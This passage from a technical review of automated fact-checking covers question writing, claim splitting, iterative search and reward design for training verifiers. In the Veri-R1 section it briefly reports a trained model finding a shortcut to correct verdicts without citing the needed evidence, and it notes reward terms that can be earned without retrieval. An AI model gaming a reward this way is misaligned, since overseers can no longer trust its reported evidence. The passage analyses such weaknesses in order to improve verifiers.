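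About 27% of the claims in the final dataset needed the extra round. Some disagreements came from a wrong verdict or a vague claim, but often the first annotator had relied on something in the fact-check without writing a question about it. An automated checker could run the same test by giving a second model only the claim and the answers. If that model can't reach a verdict, a question is probably missing.

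The annotation guidelines rule out questions that ask directly whether the claim is true, and recommend at least two questions per claim. Their main example is a claim that the percentage of immigrants in the United States in 2017 was almost tied with the historical high. Two good questions are what the country's population was in 2017 and how many immigrants lived there that year. Asking for the population without giving a year is bad because the figure changes. The answers to the two good questions give the percentage for 2017, but comparing it with the historical high requires another question about the earlier peak.

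Another example is a claim that Biden's lead had disappeared in Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania by November 11, 2020. The annotator wrote one question for each state, asking which media organisations projected a Biden win there. There were projections for three states and none for Georgia, and the verdict was "refuted".

These questions cover all four states, but they don't ask who was ahead. A news organisation can hold back its projection while a candidate is ahead, so the answer for Georgia doesn't show who was leading there. "Who was ahead in Georgia's vote count on November 11?" would have been a better question. The verdict doesn't depend on Georgia, because the claim fails if Biden was still ahead in any of the states.

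AVeriTeC also has a label for claims that are literally true but leave out important context, and uses the same label for claims with conflicting evidence. Its guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Asking who ran against her would reveal that she had no opponents, while asking only how many elections she lost would confirm the claim.

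Better questions can also improve retrieval. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined their system's Google results for 20 claims. The system had searched using each claim and questions written by BLOOM, an open model from 2022. The results contained useful evidence about nine of the claims. The researchers judged that the annotators' questions would have found such evidence for 16. The sample is small, and the annotators had an advantage because they had read the fact-checks.

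### FacTool, step by step

FacTool, a system by Chern and colleagues, checks four kinds of content in different ways. ChatGPT first extracts the claims, except from code, where each piece already counts as one claim. A model then writes the queries, and a tool such as a search engine or a Python interpreter runs them.

| Content | What counts as a claim | Query | How the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
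| Factual answer | a statement of fewer than 15 words, with pronouns replaced by names | two search queries | a model compares the claim with the search snippets |
| Code | the whole piece of code | three test inputs and three alternative solutions | the draft's output must match the majority output for every input |
| Arithmetic | a calculation and its result | Python code that compares the two | every comparison must return "true" |
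| Citation | a title, its authors and the year | the title, sent to Google Scholar | title and year must match exactly, and a model compares the authors |

The prompt for factual claims asks for two "skeptical" search queries. One of its three worked examples is:

- Claim: "The CEO of twitter is Bill Gates."
- Queries: "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter"

Both queries leave out the doubtful name and keep the company, so they can find a page that names someone else. But neither includes a date, which matters because different people hold the job over time. The queries are also so similar that the second adds little coverage. In another example, the claim is that Michael Phelps is the most decorated Olympian of all time, and the second query is just "Michael Phelps". That query keeps the doubtful name and leaves out the record the claim is about.

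The queries models wrote during the tests weren't always neutral either. To check whether a digital artwork had sold for $69 million, GPT-4 wrote one query asking for the sale price and another that included "$69 million".

### What FacTool caught

Chern and colleagues ran FacTool with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in 2023. For comparison, the same models also checked the claims by reasoning without tools (self-checking), with either no worked examples (zero-shot) or three (three-shot). The table gives F1 scores for individual claims.

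| Content | FacTool, GPT-4 | Three-shot self-checking, GPT-4 | FacTool, ChatGPT | Zero-shot self-checking, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 89.09 | 86.61 | 81.25 | 84.88 |
| Code | 92.11 | 85.26 | 84.62 | 80.88 |
| Arithmetic | 98.97 | 95.77 | 98.56 | 90.80 |
| Citations | 95.24 | 36.71 | 91.80 | 35.56 |

On factual answers, FacTool's F1 score is only slightly higher than self-checking's with GPT-4, and it is lower with ChatGPT. These scores measure how well a method recognises true claims, and 177 of the 233 factual claims were true. We can use the published precision and recall to work out how each method classified the false ones.

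| Method | False claims caught, out of 56 | True claims wrongly flagged, out of 177 |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool, GPT-4 | 45 | 26 |
| Three-shot self-checking, GPT-4 | 34 | 25 |
| FacTool, ChatGPT | 43 | 47 |
| Zero-shot self-checking, ChatGPT | 16 | 17 |

With GPT-4, searching caught 11 more errors than self-checking and raised one more false alarm. With ChatGPT, self-checking had the higher F1 score but missed 40 of the 56 false claims. FacTool missed 13 but raised 30 more false alarms.

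Some of those false alarms came from faulting a claim for leaving something out. ChatGPT rejected the statement that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice because it didn't mention that she was the first Latina on the court. Coverage concerns what a claim states or implies, and this one doesn't imply that it gives every notable fact about her.

The advantage was largest for citations. Only 33 of the 186 citations in ChatGPT's drafts were correct. FacTool with GPT-4 accepted 30, all of them correct, while three-shot self-checking accepted 125, of which 29 were correct. But FacTool checks only a citation's title, authors and year. It doesn't test whether the paper was appropriate to cite, which Chern and colleagues leave to later work.

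### Correct sums and the wrong price

FacTool's arithmetic check shows that a nearly perfect test can miss the error that matters. In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer wants 5,364,765 glasses. ChatGPT's draft correctly calculated the lower price as $3 but then applied the $5 price to every glass, giving a total of $26,823,825 instead of $21,459,061.

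FacTool correctly confirmed that 0.60 × 5 is 3 and that 5,364,765 × 5 is 26,823,825, but it didn't check how many glasses should have the lower price. Applying the draft's method to two glasses would have exposed the mistake, because they should cost $8 and the method gives $10.

This happened with other solutions too. Of the 100 solutions in the test, 53 were wrong, and FacTool with GPT-4 passed 20 of those. But it rejected every calculation that the researchers had labelled false, so the errors in those 20 solutions must have been outside the calculations, probably in how the drafts set up the problems.

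Some of the generated Python checks couldn't have failed, so they increased the apparent coverage without testing anything. For the glasses problem, one compared the text "5x" with itself. Another was supposed to check an expression for the total cost, but it made up a value for x, filled in the matching total and found that the two agreed.

In a coding task, the draft was a function that counts the vowels in a word, with "y" counting only at the end. The function wrongly ignored capital letters, but it passed FacTool's tests on "encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful". The three alternative solutions all handled capitals correctly, so they would have returned 2 for "Apple", while the draft would have returned 1. The tests also missed the most unusual rule in the task, because none of the test words ends in "y".

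Choosing the right input isn't always enough. In another task, converting numbers to binary, the draft got zero wrong. FacTool tested zero, but all three alternative solutions made the same mistake, so the majority output matched the draft's.

### When splitting loses the claim

Splitting a claim into smaller parts and checking each one can increase coverage, but it can miss an error in how the parts are connected. The false claim about Curie's 1911 prize can be split into three true statements: she won a Nobel Prize in 1911, she won a Nobel Prize in Physics, and she won more than one Nobel Prize. Together they cover every part of the original sentence except the false link between the 1911 prize and Physics.

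FacTool's extraction prompt encourages a milder version of this. Its example takes a sentence stating that the dating app Tinder displays only the last 34 photos and extracts two claims, one with the number and one that Tinder "only displays the last photos". The second claim can hardly be checked, and if a system counts it as supported, the draft looks more accurate than it is.

Comparisons are also easy to miss. ClaimDecomp includes a claim by Biden in which the statistics were correct but came from different periods, so they weren't directly comparable. PolitiFact rated it half-true, but a checker that looked up each number separately would have found nothing wrong.

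The AVeriTeC guidelines allow annotators to split a claim only when its parts are independent, such as a claim that productivity rose in both Scotland and Wales. Each part has to make sense by itself. If one sentence says that Amazon is harming retailers and the next says that towns are losing jobs, the second claim has to name Amazon as the cause. Annotators don't split claims of the form "X happened because of Y" but judge the causal link, since X and Y can both be true without Y having caused X.

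### How finely to split

Early results on splitting claims conflicted. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved the macro-F1 score on claims involving numbers by 31.6%, although the system sometimes split too finely or not enough. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4, had mixed effects on smaller models trained for fact-checking, and multiplied the cost by two to four.

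More recent work helps explain the conflict. *CREDENCE* (2026) makes the strongest argument for splitting. When a model judges a three-part claim all at once, strong evidence for two parts can outweigh a contradiction of the third. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system repeatedly made this kind of mistake. It relied on partial evidence to accept claims it hadn't split.

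Splitting the claim solves this only if the results are combined properly. *CREDENCE* describes its rule for combining them in two incompatible ways, once as a majority vote and once as a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, two supported parts would still outvote the false one.

The stricter rule raises more false alarms as the number of parts grows. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true parts and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 19% of true claims with four parts and 34% of those with eight.

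The evidence for each part matters too. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tested Qwen3-14B on split claims, giving it either passages that human annotators had picked for each part or the same evidence for the whole claim repeated after every part. Splitting significantly improved results only with the matched passages. With repeated evidence, it didn't help and often made results worse. When the labels for the parts were unreliable, leaving a part undecided did less damage than a confident mistake. A checker that splits a claim should therefore run a separate search for each part and allow "not enough information" as a result.

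Splitting a claim into questions can also distract a model. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that ClaimDecomp-style yes/no questions reduced accuracy on numerical claims, mainly because some were about points that weren't central to the claim. The several lines of reasoning the system generated for each claim already covered different aspects of it without splitting.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, looked for the best size of claim. They define

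atomicity = log₂(number of separate facts in the claim)

so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0 and a claim with four has an atomicity of 2. Below 0, the pieces become trivial. "The String is a collection of poetry", for example, produces "String exists". The researchers measured a model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident when each claim contained one fact, while a version of T5 trained for fact-checking was most confident with four.

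Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to keep splitting claims as long as splitting made the checking model more confident. On claims of two or four facts from PerplexityAI's answers, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average compared with fixed ways of splitting. On claims from ChatGPT, they call the change in accuracy a negligible gain, but their published scores imply an average fall of about 11 points, even though confidence rose. Confidence is evidently a poor guide to how finely to split, so users have to find the right size by testing the checker on claims already known to be true or false.

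Some newer systems don't split every sentence into pieces of the same size. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rate how much a sentence would benefit from splitting. A sentence with a single simple fact scores low, and one that requires connecting several facts scores high. *TriQua* (2026) splits text into basic facts but records qualifiers with each one. In the sentence about Curie, this could keep "1911" attached to "won the Nobel Prize in Physics", so that the check still concerns the prize she won that year.

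## Planning all questions at once or one after another

The claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" doesn't name the founder, so a checker has to identify the founder before looking up their birthplace. Pavlíček and colleagues use this invented claim in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* as an example of a check that needs three passages. One says that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France.

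A checker that writes a fixed list of questions has only the claim to work from. It can ask "Who founded Acme?" and "Where was the founder of Acme born?", which may be enough if a page about Acme gives the founder's birthplace. But a page about Mira's early life that never mentions Acme will be hard to find this way, and nothing in the claim would prompt anyone to ask about Alder. Follow-up questions can use the earlier answers:

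1. "Who founded Acme?" (Mira)
2. "Where was Mira born?" (Alder)
3. "Which country is Alder in?" (France)

A fixed list of questions ends by itself, but a system that asks follow-up questions needs a rule for when to stop and give a verdict.

Some claims need several facts but no follow-up questions. *QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea." The checker needs the sea's greatest depth and the distance sunlight travels through water, and it can ask for both at once. AVeriTeC's questions about Biden's lead in four states were also independent of one another.

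### How a wrong answer spreads

Suppose a checker asks "Who founded Acme?" and gets the wrong answer: Nora, an early investor born in Toronto. The checker then asks "Where was Nora born?" and treats the answer as the founder's birthplace. "Toronto" is the correct answer to the second question, but it leads the checker to reject a true claim about where the founder was born.

In a chain of questions, a wrong answer changes every question that depends on it, whereas the questions in a fixed list stay the same. If each of three answers is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A checker can reduce this risk by asking the reverse question before relying on an answer, as in the repair procedure for loaded questions. Here it could ask "Which companies did Nora found?"

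*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gives indirect evidence that an early mistake can persist. A wrong hint raised the share of final answers naming the hinted candidate from 2% to 10% for the Qwen3.5 agent and from 3% to 21% for the Nemotron agent. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the hint had retrieved the page with the right answer. Eight of the ten Qwen runs that adopted it had retrieved that page, but only three had opened it. But most runs didn't adopt the hint, and an agent may treat a hint differently from an answer it found itself.

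*ICR* (2025) describes a similar problem in conversational search, where an unsuitable early question can lead to a query that contradicts what the user wanted.

### What the model knows before its next query

FacTool writes both queries for a factual claim before it has any results. Three later systems let the model use what it has already found. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024), which scores long answers, runs a set number of searches for each fact. QACheck (Pan and colleagues) stops when a model judges that it has enough information. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) has the model either stop or write the next query in a single step.

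| System | What the model has before its next query | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool | the claim | after two queries |
| SAFE | the claim and earlier search results | after five searches by default |
| QACheck | the claim and the useful answers so far | when it judges that it knows enough, or after five rounds |
| FIRE | the claim and all search results so far | when it is confident, when its searches repeat, or at a step limit |

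SAFE's fixed number of searches makes it slow and expensive. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE took almost 29 minutes and $0.49 per long answer, and that many of the search results were duplicates. Their method compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact. On 786 facts from biographies, this method agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE. The Wikipedia step may explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that SAFE's extra searches made its verdicts worse.

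Before each question, QACheck checks whether it can already judge the claim. If not, it writes another question, and a separate step answers it without being given the claim. The system then discards answers that add nothing useful. On claims that require two, three or four linked facts, QACheck's F1 scores were 55.7, 54.7 and 52.4. InstructGPT, the same underlying model, scored 57.2, 53.7 and 51.8 with step-by-step reasoning alone. The differences may be small partly because QACheck's answers also came from InstructGPT's memory by default, so its questions could not bring in outside evidence.

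### FIRE and the decision to stop

At each step, FIRE prompts the model to either give a verdict or write one search query. The model starts with no evidence, so it can judge the claim from memory if it is confident.

Xie and colleagues found that models kept writing near-identical queries, even when told to look for new information. An extra prompt asking for more varied queries didn't improve the results. Ending the search after two very similar queries or sets of results worked better. On 631 claims, it cut the cost of searching from $0.44 to $0.29 without reducing the F1 scores. But a model can run out of new queries before it has enough evidence. FIRE still has to choose between "true" and "false" then, when "not enough information" might be the right verdict.

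Requiring at least one search for every claim nearly doubled the search cost without improving the F1 scores, and requiring two slightly lowered them. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE's model costs were on average 7.6 times lower than those of three other systems, including FacTool and SAFE, and its search costs were 16.5 times lower. The researchers report that it performed slightly better overall.

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE's savings came with more missed errors on the factual claims from FacTool's own test. The published recall figures imply that SAFE caught about 44 of the 56 false claims and FIRE about 33, though FIRE also raised about 11 fewer false alarms. Both systems had an F1 score of 0.87 for recognising true claims. With GPT-4o, they differed by only about three false claims caught, and on two other sets of claims, GPT-4o-mini caught about the same share of false claims with either system.

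These results suggest that a model's confidence can be a poor reason to stop checking a claim about something it misremembers. Confidence also depends on the instructions. In one set of claims, GPT-4o-mini judged most without searching when it wrote out its reasoning, but usually searched at least once when told not to write it out.

### The cost of extra questions

Follow-up questions take longer than a fixed list of the same length. A system can run all the searches on a list at the same time, but it can't ask where Mira was born until it has her name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) identifies this delay as the main drawback of searching in rounds, because the system must retrieve documents and generate text again in each round.

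More questions can also make the verdict worse. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) tests GPT-4o-mini with one to five questions per claim. On claims that link two facts, the F1 score rose from 0.472 with one question to 0.600 with three, then fell to 0.538 with five, probably because some extra queries were redundant or brought in irrelevant material. On claims that link four facts, performance kept improving up to four or five questions. The best number therefore depends on the claim, and *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to choose it.

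### Five procedures on the same claims

Pavlíček and colleagues compared different ways of searching while keeping the model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, the same. Their 293 claims came from FEVER (100 claims based on Wikipedia), FEVER 2.0 (93 claims, many of them written to be difficult for automated checkers) and AVeriTeC (100 claims). They tested five procedures:

- **Single search:** the claim itself is the only query.
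- **Follow-ups if needed:** the system searches with the claim, then the model says whether the passages are enough and, if not, which fact is missing. It can search up to twice more.
- **Planned questions:** the model writes up to three questions before searching, then one follow-up query for each question that remains unanswered.
- **Linked questions:** the model plans up to four steps and puts each answer into the next query. A program first checks that the quotation supporting the answer appears in the source.
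- **Tool agent:** the model chooses its own searches and which passages to read, with a limit of six searches and twelve steps.

After each procedure, the model judged the original claim using at most eight passages. Its input left out the intermediate answers, except with linked questions. Leaving them out prevents an unsupported answer from directly influencing the verdict, although the answer can still affect which passages the system finds.

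The table shows accuracy with the small document stores, which contained only evidence selected by annotators.

| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Follow-ups if needed | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Planned questions | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
| Linked questions | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
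| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |

Planned questions took more than four times as many model calls as a single search and did no better. But extra searching could not have helped much with these evidence stores, because the single search had already retrieved nearly all the available evidence. For 99 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the entire store fit within the eight-passage limit.

The apparent losses from planning and follow-ups are also misleading. Under these two procedures, 22 verdicts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right compared with the single search. In 21 of those cases, the model received the same final request as after the single search, so the change came from variation between runs, not from the questions.

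Linked questions did much worse, largely because the model often failed to produce output in the required format. This happened on 58 of the 293 claims, compared with five for the single search. The researchers counted these failures as wrong even when the model went on to give a verdict. The result shows that a 9-billion-parameter model had trouble following a complicated procedure, but it doesn't show that linked questions are a bad idea. The researchers didn't test linked questions, the method best suited to the Acme claim, on the full stores, where evidence was hard to find.

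### The full evidence stores

Extra searches of the full stores of Wikipedia passages and archived web pages could find more evidence, because the single search did not return all the evidence for 19 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had any.

| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Follow-ups if needed | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
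| Planned questions | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

The single search lost 17 to 29 points compared with the small stores, and no other procedure recovered more than a few of them. Planned questions changed the passages the model read for about four claims in five. They corrected 18 of the single search's wrong verdicts but made 16 of its correct verdicts wrong.

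The agent searched the most but delivered complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search. On FEVER, for example, it delivered all the evidence for 43 claims, compared with 54 for the single search. It had found all the evidence for 48 claims but left some out of its final selection for five of them. In 71 of its 293 investigations, it stopped because it repeated an action, much like the models that kept repeating queries in FIRE.

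On the Wikipedia claims with evidence, the single search led to 101 correct verdicts out of 128 in both kinds of store. Almost all the loss was on the claims labelled "not enough information", where related pages prompted definite verdicts. More searching would probably find more of those pages.

### What the comparison can and cannot detect

Each set had about 100 claims, so the researchers' statistical test can detect a difference only if one procedure gets at least eight to twelve more claims right than another, depending on how many verdicts differ. Running the single search again on the full stores changed its accuracy by four points on FEVER, five on FEVER 2.0 and two on AVeriTeC.

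The server kept reloading the model, which may have caused some of this variation. The researchers repeated the full-store comparison with the model loaded only once, and identical requests then gave much more consistent results. Follow-ups corrected seven verdicts and spoiled one, raising accuracy by 1.0, 4.3 and 1.0 points on the three sets. This is the study's best sign of a benefit, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Planned questions corrected 21 verdicts and spoiled 19, and the agent corrected 34 and spoiled 24.

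The researchers also tested the agent on 714 Wikipedia claims they hadn't used before. It was right on 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search, and used almost nine model calls per claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.2 to +2.1 points, so a large benefit on claims of this kind is unlikely. The agent had looked most promising on AVeriTeC claims, but there was no second set of those to test it on.

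The researchers had used the original 293 claims while developing their system, which could have affected the comparison in either direction. They also tested the search procedures with only one small model, and a larger one might plan better questions.

### Errors that another search can't fix

The researchers traced how far the evidence had got for each of the single search's errors on claims that had evidence.

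| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Some of it was missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the store, but the search didn't find all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but some didn't make the final eight passages | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| The model had all of it and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
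| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the full stores, only 20 of the 90 errors came after the model had received all the evidence, so search matters much more under realistic conditions. Even then, better queries would most obviously help with the 28 errors where the search missed evidence that was in the store. For 37 others, the store lacked a web page that the annotators had cited, although a different page might have served just as well. The 20 may be an overestimate, because for AVeriTeC the researchers checked only that the model had a passage from every cited page, not that it was the right passage.

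Some errors came from the rules that check the model's verdict. In the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" on 33 claims even though it had all the evidence and a definite verdict was correct. The model had given no definite verdict in 15 of these cases, and a rule had overturned its definite verdict in the other 18. One rule adds scrutiny to claims that report what somebody said, and it wrongly included "35% of revenue goes to states" because it parsed "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, a bigger change than planned questions made in either kind of store.

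### Studies in which follow-up questions helped

Malon (2024), in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web*, tested asking questions one after another on 200 AVeriTeC claims, using GPT-4o and Google. After each answer, the model could declare the claim true or false or ask one more question, up to a limit of five. This system was right on 75.0% of the claims, compared with 70.5% when GPT-4o wrote all the questions at once.

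Only part of that gain came from asking follow-ups. In the better system, the first question came from a T5 model trained on AVeriTeC's questions, which mostly began with a simple rephrasing of the claim. When GPT-4o wrote the first question too, accuracy was 72.0%. The fairest comparison is therefore 72.0% against 70.5%, a difference of three claims out of 200.

The way the system reached its final verdict mattered more. Accuracy was 70.5% if the system kept the verdict the model gave when it stopped asking questions, and 75.0% if the model then reconsidered all the questions and answers. It may therefore be best to separate a model's decision to stop from its verdict on the claim.

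In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure based on FIRE in which a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, could request a second search if the first was not enough. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, accuracy rose from 38.1% with one search to 47.6%, a net gain of six claims. On 55 claims about climate change from social media, it fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, a net loss of two. The second search also supplied eight passages instead of three, so some of the gain may come from the additional passages.

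The AVeriTeC result looks worse when compared with Opus's accuracy without evidence, which was 81.0%, though Opus may have remembered some of these claims from its training. With evidence selected by annotators, it reached 87.3%. The model therefore lost about 27 correct verdicts with a single search, and the follow-up search recovered six of them. Follow-ups have more room to help when the first search is this poor, but improving the first search could help more.

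In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) let a model run any number of web searches. On claims from PolitiFact, this raised the macro-F1 score of a GPT-4 model from 58.9% to 71.7%. On FEVER 2.0, the score stayed at about 85%. The main comparison was with no search, so the gain shows that searching helped, but not whether several rounds helped more than one. The model could also find PolitiFact's own verdicts, and it used that site more than any other. In a version with a different search engine, blocking PolitiFact lowered the score from 70.3% to 66.9%, still well above the score without search.

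The largest reported benefit of searching in rounds comes from scientific questions that link several facts. These questions resemble the Acme claim more than most FEVER claims do. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), GPT-4o answered 56.3% of the questions correctly when it received all the correct passages at once, and 82.0% when it searched in rounds. Telling it to reason through the same set of correct passages raised its accuracy to 78.1%. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore account for about 85% of the apparent advantage of searching in rounds, and a checker can reason this way without asking more questions.

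## Training models to write questions and measuring the result

Most of the systems so far write questions by following a prompt with a few worked examples, and nothing corrects the model when it writes a bad question. Training can correct it if developers can score the questions. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task several times, a formula called the reward scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

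### What a training signal can reward

The simplest training signal is whether the final verdict is correct. Suppose a model is checking the claim that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics. It writes a question about when she was born, then answers "refuted" from memory because the 1911 prize was in Chemistry. It receives the same reward as a model that wrote a question about the prize's field.

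A second signal is the retrieval of known evidence, meaning passages that annotators have already linked to the claim. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, combined it with the verdict. Their models search up to three times, then give a verdict and list the evidence for it:

reward = 2 × w × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) + evidence overlap + (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0)

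The evidence overlap is the number of items that appear in both the model's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The weight w is 1 if the model cites all the annotated evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. When the researchers removed w, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began to cite the complete evidence much less often after about 60 training steps. They believe the model had found a shortcut to correct verdicts.

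Claims labelled "not enough information" always get a w of 1, so a model can earn the full verdict reward on them without finding anything. On one set of scientific claims, training raised the Qwen model's share of fully correct results from 64% to 90% for claims with this label, but only from 2% to 11% for supported claims.

A reward for retrieving evidence is a weak measure of how well a query is worded. In a small document store, almost any query will find the annotated passage, even a query that copies the draft's error. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) adds that a single retrieved document can earn some of these rewards, and that others rely on word overlap with the known evidence, which is a noisy measure. *QREF* (2026) describes a better comparison. A model rewrites a search agent's queries and earns a reward when the new queries retrieve more of the needed evidence than the originals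 did.

The third signal is how closely a question resembles questions written by people. "Did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" shares nine of its ten words with "In which field did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?" If a person wrote the second question, a reward based on shared words will give the first a high score, although it names the wrong field. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because it gives the few words that make a question open no more weight than the rest.

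*DecomposeRL* tries to reward each question for its contribution. A judging model gives a verdict on a claim using the answers to all the questions, then gives another with one answer removed.

| Verdict with the answer | Verdict without it | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 1 |
| right | right | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |
| wrong | right | −1 |

A set of questions gets the score of its worst question. The researchers had first used the judge to rate each question's relevance, but it gave about 0.9 to almost all of them, even those only loosely related to the claim.

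This reward can still favour a useless question. An irrelevant question gets half a point if the judge would reach the right verdict anyway. Each of two good questions that confirm each other also gets half a point, because the judge needs only one of them.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward and six others, giving it fixed evidence so that retrieval couldn't affect the results. Removing the reward for necessary questions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on familiar kinds of claims, but by 4.8 points on two unfamiliar sets, from 69.8% to 65.0%. The untrained model scored 68.5% on those sets when it reasoned step by step, so most of the reward's benefit there came from preventing training from lowering accuracy.

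### VeriFY: questioning one's own answer

VeriFY, a method from Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trains a model to check its answers to factual questions without search or other outside help. The training data comes from 87,622 trivia questions. For each one:

1. The model gives a first answer.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a verification question.
3. The first model answers it without seeing its first answer.
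4. With the verification question and answer in view, it answers the original question again.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and revised answers agree.

If the model gives the same answer to the original question and a reworded version, the training example ends with the first answer. Otherwise, it ends with a refusal. For example, when asked who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, the model first said Eisenhower, then correctly answered "Truman" to a reworded question. Because the answers differed, the training example leaves out the correct answer and teaches the model to say that it doesn't know.

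The researchers kept only examples in which a right first answer had passed the check or a wrong one had failed it. The training data therefore leaves out errors that the model repeated.

Training on these examples could also teach the model their wrong answers. To prevent this, the researchers masked hallucinated answers from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ log p(token), summed over every stage except hallucinated answers

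A token is a word or piece of a word. The model still reads "Eisenhower" as context, but training doesn't reward it for writing that answer. A stricter version, span masking, also doesn't reward it for writing anything before the last hallucinated answer.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions. Knowledge probing trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong. With self-consistency, the model samples several answers and refuses if too few agree.

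| Version | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY, hallucinated answers masked | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

VeriFY with masking more than halved the wrong answers and lost few correct ones. It did only slightly better than self-consistency here, although it doesn't need repeated samples. Masking increased correct answers in all eight models tested, but also increased wrong answers in five of them. Part of its effect was to make models more willing to answer.

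### Are VeriFY's questions open?

Altinisik and colleagues describe nine strategies for writing the verification question. Their examples all check the wrong answer "Toronto" to a question about Canada's capital. Here are six of them:

| Strategy | Example | Does it test the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "What Canadian city serves as the official seat of the national government?" | Yes. It is open and leaves out Toronto. |
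| Abstraction | "What role does Toronto play in Canada's political system", followed by a choice of roles | Yes, but it names Toronto. |
| Disjunction | "If Toronto were the capital of Canada, which city would host the Canadian Parliament?" | Poorly. "Toronto" is a reasonable reply to the hypothetical. |
| Inverse | "Toronto is the capital of which country?" | Poorly. It presupposes the error. |
| Temporal | "When and why was Toronto chosen as the capital of Canada?" | Poorly. It presupposes the error. |
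| Justification | "Why do you say that Toronto is the capital of Canada?" | Poorly. It presupposes the error. |

Rephrasing is the only one of the nine that leaves Toronto out. With the others, the question repeats the first answer, so hiding that answer achieves little. The model still has the wrong answer in view when it gives its revised answer.

The researchers trained models on one strategy at a time, which nearly isolates the effect of the questions. Their F1 score combines the share of answers the model gives that are correct with the share of previously correct answers that it still gives. Rephrasing scored highest on both models tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 81.2, compared with 78.3 to 80.3 for the other strategies. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 91.2, compared with 89.9 to 90.6. These results slightly favour open questions.

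Combining more strategies helped until there were about four, and the later experiments used the best four. At least three of those four must have produced questions that named the doubtful answer.

The gaps are small, so a model may be learning which of its answers to doubt rather than relying mainly on the verification question. This explanation also fits an experiment in which Gemma 2 9B trained on examples built from a Qwen model's answers rather than its own. It refused only 1.5% of questions, even though the same larger model had written the verification questions. A more direct test would be to give the trained model an irrelevant verification question and see whether its refusals change.

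### JointCQ: claims and queries together

In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to extract claims from an answer and write a search query for each one in a single step. They collected four small models' answers to 4,000 questions in English and Chinese. They then used Qwen3-32B to extract the claims, write the queries and judge the quality of both.

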